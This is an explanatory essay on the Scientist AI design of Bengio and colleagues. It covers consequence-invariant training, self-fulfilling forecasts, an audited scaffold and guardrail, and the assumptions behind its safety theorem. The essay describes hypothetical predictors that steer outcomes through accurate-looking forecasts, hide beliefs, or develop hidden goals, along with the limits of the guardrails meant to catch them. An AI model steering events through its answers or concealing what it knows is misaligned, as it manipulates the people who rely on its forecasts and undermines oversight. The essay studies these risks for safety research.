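The most important restriction is that nothing in training may reward, penalize or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers. This covers the training objective, the rule for updating the model and the choice among checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. For example, a developer with two checkpoints that fit the dataset equally well may not release both for a month and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often, because those forecasts might have come true by influencing people.

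### Choosing the answer to publish

The predictor's training target has only one value for each question, even when several published answers would be consistent. The choice among them arises at deployment and belongs to separate computer code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold. The scaffold looks for an answer q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(deployed answer = q)).

For the bank, the scaffold would query the predictor about the outcome of each possible answer and find that 0.1 and 0.9 both satisfy the condition. It must then choose between them using explicit criteria that people have audited. One permitted criterion is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. If the harm is a bank failure, that answer would be 0.1.

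No answer satisfies the condition for the road. The scaffold can choose the answer that comes closest, 0.5, but the road then jams only 10% of the time. The design also lets the scaffold withhold its answer, which may be better than publishing an inaccurate one.

The scaffold includes a guardrail that compares the predicted risk of a specified harm if the system publishes an answer with the risk if it does not. It measures the difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If publishing would raise the risk from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the scaffold would withhold the answer.

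Consequences therefore influence what the whole system publishes, but through written criteria that people can inspect, not through training that could give the predictor goals of its own. These criteria still depend on the predictor's estimates, so an inaccurate estimate of harm can lead even carefully audited code to make a bad choice.

### A random walk with many consistent answers

Bengio and colleagues consider swaps of future outcomes that leave the past and all the prior's probabilities unchanged. They call a training process consequence-invariant if applying any such swap to the predictor both before and after a training update does not change the probability of that update. They prove that the ideal predictor, the Bayesian posterior, gives the same answer to a question and to its swapped version.

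In one example, a point moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The probability that it moves right is the predictor's published answer, limited to the range from 25% to 75%. If the published answer is 60%, the point moves right 60% of the time. Every answer in that range is perfectly accurate once published, so a predictor could steer the point by choosing among them.

Suppose the predictor steers toward position 10 by answering 75% whenever the point is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Starting from 0, the point moves right by an average of half a unit per step and reaches 10 after about 20 steps. Checking the forecasts' accuracy would reveal nothing wrong.

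Now consider a mirror that swaps left and right around 0. The prior in this example treats the two directions alike, so a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | position z) + Q(right | position −z) = 1.

A predictor that obeys the rule must answer 50% at position 0, and if it answers 75% at position 5, it must answer 25% at position −5. The steering predictor answers 75% at both 5 and −5, so it breaks the rule. A predictor that obeys the rule cannot pull the point toward 10 from every starting position, because any pull toward 10 at one position comes with an equal pull toward −10 at the opposite position.

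Bengio and colleagues state two limits of this protection. First, it does not prevent a predictor from steering the point toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. For example, a predictor that answers 25% at position 5 and 75% at position −5 follows the rule and keeps the point near 0. Second, the protection depends on how many suitable mirror images an outcome has and whether the predictor's language can describe them. They do not analyze how often outcomes have suitable mirror images that the language can describe.

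The second limit matters for practical questions, such as whether a bank will fail. Failure and survival usually have different probabilities, and each affects many other events. Simply swapping them would change the prior, so the rule might do little to determine which forecast to give. In a variant of the random walk, the positions form a ring and a random shift after deployment makes them all equally likely. The rule then prevents steering toward any particular position, but few real situations are that symmetrical.

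The rule describes an ideal predictor, but a partly trained one can still have lopsided errors. The formal requirement applies to the training process. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is strong and hard to verify by testing a system from outside.

### When later observations enter the next dataset

Fixing the dataset removes the feedback cycle within one training run. However, Bengio and colleagues allow later observations, including the effects of published answers, to enter a larger dataset for a subsequent run:

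dataset 1 → predictor 1 → published answers 1 → outcomes 1 → dataset 2 → predictor 2 → …

Dataset 1 also has a direct arrow to dataset 2, because the old observations remain.

They respond to concerns about this path by arguing that the current training run does not reward attempts to influence future data. Predictor 1 finishes training before its answers have any effect, so causing a bank failure cannot improve its score. Predictor 2 can learn from the failure as an ordinary historical event.

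This addresses the concern about incentives within a run but leaves the bias in the data. Suppose predictor 1 publishes a failure probability of 0.1 for 100 similar banks, and ten fail. The records then contain no case in which customers read a forecast of 0.9. As with credit scores, separating the forecast's effect from the banks' own risk would require some variation in the published forecasts or good assumptions about how people respond to them.

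The random walk shows how an accidental error can pass from one version to the next. Suppose a simpler predictor does not account for the effect of its answers on the steps, and each version's forecast is the share of steps to the right in its training data. The first 1,000 steps occur before any forecast, with a 50% chance of moving right. By chance, 52% of them might go right, so predictor 1 would forecast 52%. Publishing that forecast changes the actual chance to 52%, so the next 1,000 steps seem to confirm it.

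If each version learned only from the latest 1,000 steps, these chance errors would build up, and after 25 rounds the typical distance from 50% would be about 8 percentage points. If each dataset kept all the earlier steps, it would stay near 2 points no matter how many rounds followed, for the same reason that accumulating text limits model collapse. However, a growing dataset does not correct an early error that has become self-confirming.

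Selecting among versions could do more damage. Suppose a developer releases several predictors for the random walk and builds the next generation from the one with the lowest squared error after deployment. A predictor that always answers 50% has an expected error of 0.25, while one that always answers 75% has an expected error of 0.1875. Both are accurate, but the second makes the steps easier to predict. Repeated selection would favor answers near 25% or 75%, even if no individual training run rewarded them.

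Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this with a design in which the results of deployment do not affect how future predictors are selected. They warn that training a predictor through interaction with the world would restore the pressure. However, their formal requirement covers how checkpoints are selected within a training process, and their theorem does not model successive generations of predictors. Protection across generations therefore depends on how developers behave.

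Developers will find it hard to ignore results from deployment completely. If a predictor makes serious mistakes, they will probably change the prior, the training method or the rules for preparing data. They may also spend more on a design that customers like. Each of these choices can add the path

published answers → outcomes → developers' choices → next predictor.

A random holdout could make such choices safer. If nobody reads the forecast in the random walk, the point moves right 50% of the time. The predictor that always answers 50% still has an expected error of 0.25, but the error of the one that answers 75% rises to 0.3125. Developers who compared versions only on hidden answers would no longer favor the one that makes the world more predictable. The hidden answers would need the same protection against leaks as those of a counterfactual oracle.

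### Publishing a set of answers

Heitzig argues that choosing among consistent answers is itself an action, and that a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses. The proposed alternative is to publish a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. Readers may respond to the whole set or to any part of it, so the set C must satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where f(C′) is the probability of the event if the system publishes the set C′. In words, C must contain exactly the outcomes that could result from readers acting on some part of C. The system reports the smallest such set, which Heitzig proves always exists.

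To find the set in simple cases, the system starts with no answer and repeatedly adds the outcomes that readers' responses could produce. Suppose drivers respond to the highest probability in the set, and the road jams 90% of the time without a forecast. The first set is {0.9}. Publishing 0.9 would reduce the probability of a jam to 0.1, so the system adds 0.1. Publishing 0.1 alone would lead back to 0.9, and publishing both would lead to 0.1. The set already contains both results, so it is complete.

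If bank customers also respond to the highest number, and the bank fails 10% of the time without a forecast, the designs compare as follows:

| Question | Counterfactual oracle | Consistent single answers | Heitzig's smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the bank fail? | 10% | 10% and 90% | 10% |
| Will the road jam? | 90% | None | 10% and 90% |

For the road, the set is consistent even though no single number is, but it is less useful than a single number to a driver choosing a route. For the bank, the smallest set omits the consistent answer of 90%, because the process starting from no forecast never reaches it. Heitzig offers a variant in which the set includes every consistent single answer, so it would contain both 10% and 90%.

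This approach removes the choice at deployment but still requires estimates of how people would respond to different answers. The Scientist AI's scaffold needs similar estimates. As a compromise, LawZero's earlier overview suggests choosing the consistent answer that commits the system to the least about the future. An audited preference for less harm would be more useful where one consistent answer is clearly dangerous, as in the bank example, but it gives the people who define harm some control over what happens.

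### Objections to a passive predictor

A common objection to the Scientist AI is that a system must act to learn about cause and effect or to do competitive research. Records alone often fit several causal explanations. However, the design can use experiments that people have already performed, and Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold search databases or run other tools. The predictor could use the results as information without being rewarded for their effects on the world. This makes a passive predictor more plausible but does not show that it would match a system trained through its own experiments.

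Fornasiere and colleagues accept that, under this restriction, the Scientist AI is supposed to average the predictions of two theories that fit the existing data equally well, rather than seek an experiment that would decide between them. People, or a separate system with explicit goals, would have to choose the experiment.

A predictor might also know more than it reports, or develop hidden goals that training did not directly reward. In the design, an explainer proposes statements that could support an answer, and the predictor assigns them probabilities, so reviewers can inspect part of its reasoning. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs the system cannot express in words might remain hidden. They argue that using such beliefs to cause serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which should be rare.

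### What the safety result assumes

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. The result is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training error, and C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But nobody can currently calculate either number for a realistic system.

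Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny for harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harm occurs only if a mental health chatbot's guardrail misses 100 dangerous replies for each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The real probability could be much higher, because a single misunderstanding could make a guardrail miss the same kind of reply for every user.

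C should be small because consequence-invariant training does not directly favor dangerous predictors. However, an ordinary feature that helps a predictor fit the data could happen to be common among dangerous ones. The theorem requires a limit on this effect but does not prove that actual training methods stay within it.

The theorem also measures harm using the Bayesian posterior's probabilities, which could be wrong if the dataset contains too little information about a danger. Even with the ideal predictor, the guardrail must keep the total risk acceptable over a whole period of use. If ten published answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.4, just below a threshold of 0.5, and these increases add up, a risk of 1% becomes about 36%. Deliberate misuse, several predictors influencing one another, and agents built around the predictor need separate safety arguments.

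The safety result is therefore conditional, and LawZero has not yet built the full system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm for it. They propose testing the theorem's assumptions by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.
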